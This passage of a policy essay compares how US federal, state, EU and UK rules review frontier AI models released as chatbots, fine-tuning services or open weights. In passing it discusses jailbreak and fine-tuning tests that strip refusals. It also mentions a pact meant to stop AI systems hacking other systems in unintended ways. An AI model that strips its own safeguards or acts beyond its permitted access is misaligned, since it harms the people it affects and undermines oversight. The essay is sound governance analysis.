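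The framework leaves out open-weight models, although their developers keep the least control after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Axios' sources added that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

Axios describes an exemption for open models in general, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes one for those made by American companies. The difference matters little in practice, because a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer a model for review by American security agencies.

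The administration has given no public reason for the exemption, but it could have several. Open models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months. If an American open model is weaker than a Chinese one that anyone can already download, reviewing it would protect hardly anyone. A review could also delay American developers by a month while their Chinese competitors publish when they like. And because the threshold is vague, a small company might spend money on lawyers and secure facilities and then learn that its model was never a concern.

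The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because the framework already leaves out models that aren't capable enough. Suppose the threshold is 60 on a set of hacking tasks (again, the numbers are invented):

| Open-weight model | Score after testers retrain it | With the threshold alone | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | No review | No review |
| B | 70 | Review | No review |

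The exemption affects only model B, which the government has most reason to examine. Open models are usually weaker, so we can expect few reviews, but that doesn't justify skipping the review of a strong one.

Competition with China is a better argument, because a month is a significant part of a lead that may last only four to seven months. However, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If a Chinese company can wait that long, a two-week review for the rare American open model above the threshold would probably do little harm.

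A vague threshold should be made clearer. The order already lets a developer ask whether its model is covered. For an open-weight model, agencies could answer after a few days of testing it with its refusals removed. A small developer would then need lawyers or its own secure facility only if the model scored high.

The exemption may not be permanent. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies in August they were considering whether to include open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) relays that models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities jumped. But somebody has to test a model to detect the jump. If the first person to do so has downloaded the weights, the review will come too late to affect that release and can at best inform a decision about the next one.

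The rule that the framework shouldn't restrict open models after release is easier to accept, since nobody can recall the copies. But it makes review before publication more important, and the exemption removes that review.

Under the exemption, a developer can still ask CAISI to test a model, hire outside evaluators, or do its own retraining as a test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But the developer decides whether to test, and may also do most of the testing.

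### Voluntary reviews in practice

The administration calls its system voluntary, but companies have reasons to doubt that. In June, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because the White House had asked it to delay a wider launch, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said such restrictions departed from the president's own strategy of winning through innovation.

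In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who get their restricted hacking models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats this and quotes an official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Both may be narrowly accurate, because approving a list of early users is different from approving the public release. But a company that had just seen Fable 5 disappear might not feel free to ignore either request.

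This kind of pressure works only while the company still controls the model. A similar letter sent to the developer of an open-weight model three days after publication would come too late. The government therefore has the least informal power over open-weight releases, which it has also chosen not to review.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a further voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways" (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). Trump said he might create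 a ten-person board to police AI safety.

Those promises mostly address the summer's break-ins. An auditor who checks whether a model follows its designers' intentions may learn a lot about how it behaves inside the company, but little about what a criminal could do with it after retraining it. The reported terms don't distinguish between forms of release, and by November the administration hadn't explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

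### Bills in Congress

Proposals in Congress this year include the draft Great American AI Act, a Senate draft reported in September and a framework that Senator Maria Cantwell put forward in October. None appears to have become law by early December. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from early June that would create a national system for governing AI and temporarily override some state laws. Such an override could remove state duties before federal ones were ready to replace them, unless Congress coordinated the timing.

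The effect of any such law on the three access modes will depend heavily on how it defines a release. A law that requires testing when a company offers a service to the public may not cover a company that only publishes weights. If testing is instead required for each new model, the law may not cover a fine-tuning API that opens six months after the chatbot, because the underlying model hasn't changed. A bill could avoid both problems by requiring a new assessment whenever a company gives outsiders a new way to use or alter a covered model.

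### State laws

California's SB 53 covers all three kinds of release but doesn't prescribe a different test for each. It treats a company as deploying a model when the company makes it available for others to use, modify or copy. A chatbot lets people use the model, a fine-tuning API lets them modify it, and open weights let them do all three.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. If its framework allowed it, a company could therefore comply after testing only the chatbot version of a model whose weights it was about to publish. If a company doesn't follow its framework, California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1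 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

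Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An annual audit can show whether a developer routinely tests the wrong version of its models, but it often won't coincide with a release, because a company may launch two or more models between audits.

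Revenue thresholds treat access modes differently in a less obvious way, because a company that sells access to a model is more likely to earn $500 million than one that gives the weights away. A small developer could publish a model as capable as OpenAI's and avoid most of California's duties, even though its users would have more ways to misuse it. The threshold protects start-ups from paperwork, which is a sensible aim, but a threshold based on the model's measured abilities would fit the risk better.

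None of the three laws provides for a state agency to test a model before its release. The laws give the public more documents and let regulators punish companies that break their promises, but the companies choose most of the tests. The laws may also face federal opposition. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a separate Colorado AI law, according to Pillsbury. The June draft would have temporarily overridden some state laws.

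### The European Union

On paper, the EU has the strictest rules. Its AI Act requires developers to test models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

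Under the code's chapter on safety and security, testers' efforts to bring out a model's abilities should match both what likely misusers could realistically do and the setting in which people are expected to use the model, including its tools and agent software.

For a chatbot, the first instruction means testing with jailbreaks, and the second means testing with the chatbot's own tools. If a company sells fine-tuning, likely misusers can retrain the model, so testers should retrain it too. If the company publishes the weights, testers should assume that misusers face none of its filters. The code doesn't spell out these three cases. It also leaves companies to judge who the likely misusers are, so a company that expected a teenager would run a much easier test than one that expected a criminal group with a million dollars.

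The code is more direct about safeguards. They have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how the company plans to release and distribute the model. A company that relied on trained refusals backed by filters might meet this requirement for a chatbot. It could hardly rely on refusals for open weights, because no known refusal training survives determined fine-tuning, so it would have to show that the model was safe without refusals. The code's examples of suitable protection include giving access only to vetted users at first and waiting before releasing the weights for download.

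The EU's AI Act frees many open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. The EU thus exempts small open models but still requires testing of the strongest ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the American framework reportedly does.

Its rules on theft follow the form of release more closely. Companies that sign the code must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. Models weaker than one that people can already download are exempt, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. This applies the marginal-risk argument to security rather than to the decision to publish.

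The companies still organise the testing. They normally also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they should give some outside researchers free access to the most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Those researchers can then compare the two, whereas American testers need the company's agreement to do so.

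Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would end access to a chatbot in Europe but would remove few copies of an open-weight model. The threat of a fine might be more effective for open weights, because it gives the developer a reason to test properly before publishing.

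### Britain

UK AISI has no comparable legal power. It depends on companies to let it test their closed models, and it can only advise them on what to fix.

American policy may now be hindering UK AISI's testing. Press reports have described a request from Washington that US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The June executive order contains no such request and doesn't mention Britain, but its timetable could have the same effect. It gives American agencies up to 30 days with a model before any other trusted partner receives it. UK AISI has to wait until then if it counts as a trusted partner; otherwise the order doesn't provide for it to receive the model. People who attended the August briefings told Axios that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

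The wait matters most for a chatbot, since early results give a company time to strengthen its filters before launch. If the British testers received the model when trusted partners did, a week before the public launch, they would have time for little more than their automated tests. A company could avoid this by giving both governments the model on the same day. The arrangement is voluntary, so the order wouldn't forbid that, but a company that depends on Washington's goodwill might be reluctant to do it.

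Once an open-weight model is released, UK AISI can download and retrain it without anyone's permission and test it for as long as it likes, but by then everyone else can download and retrain it too.
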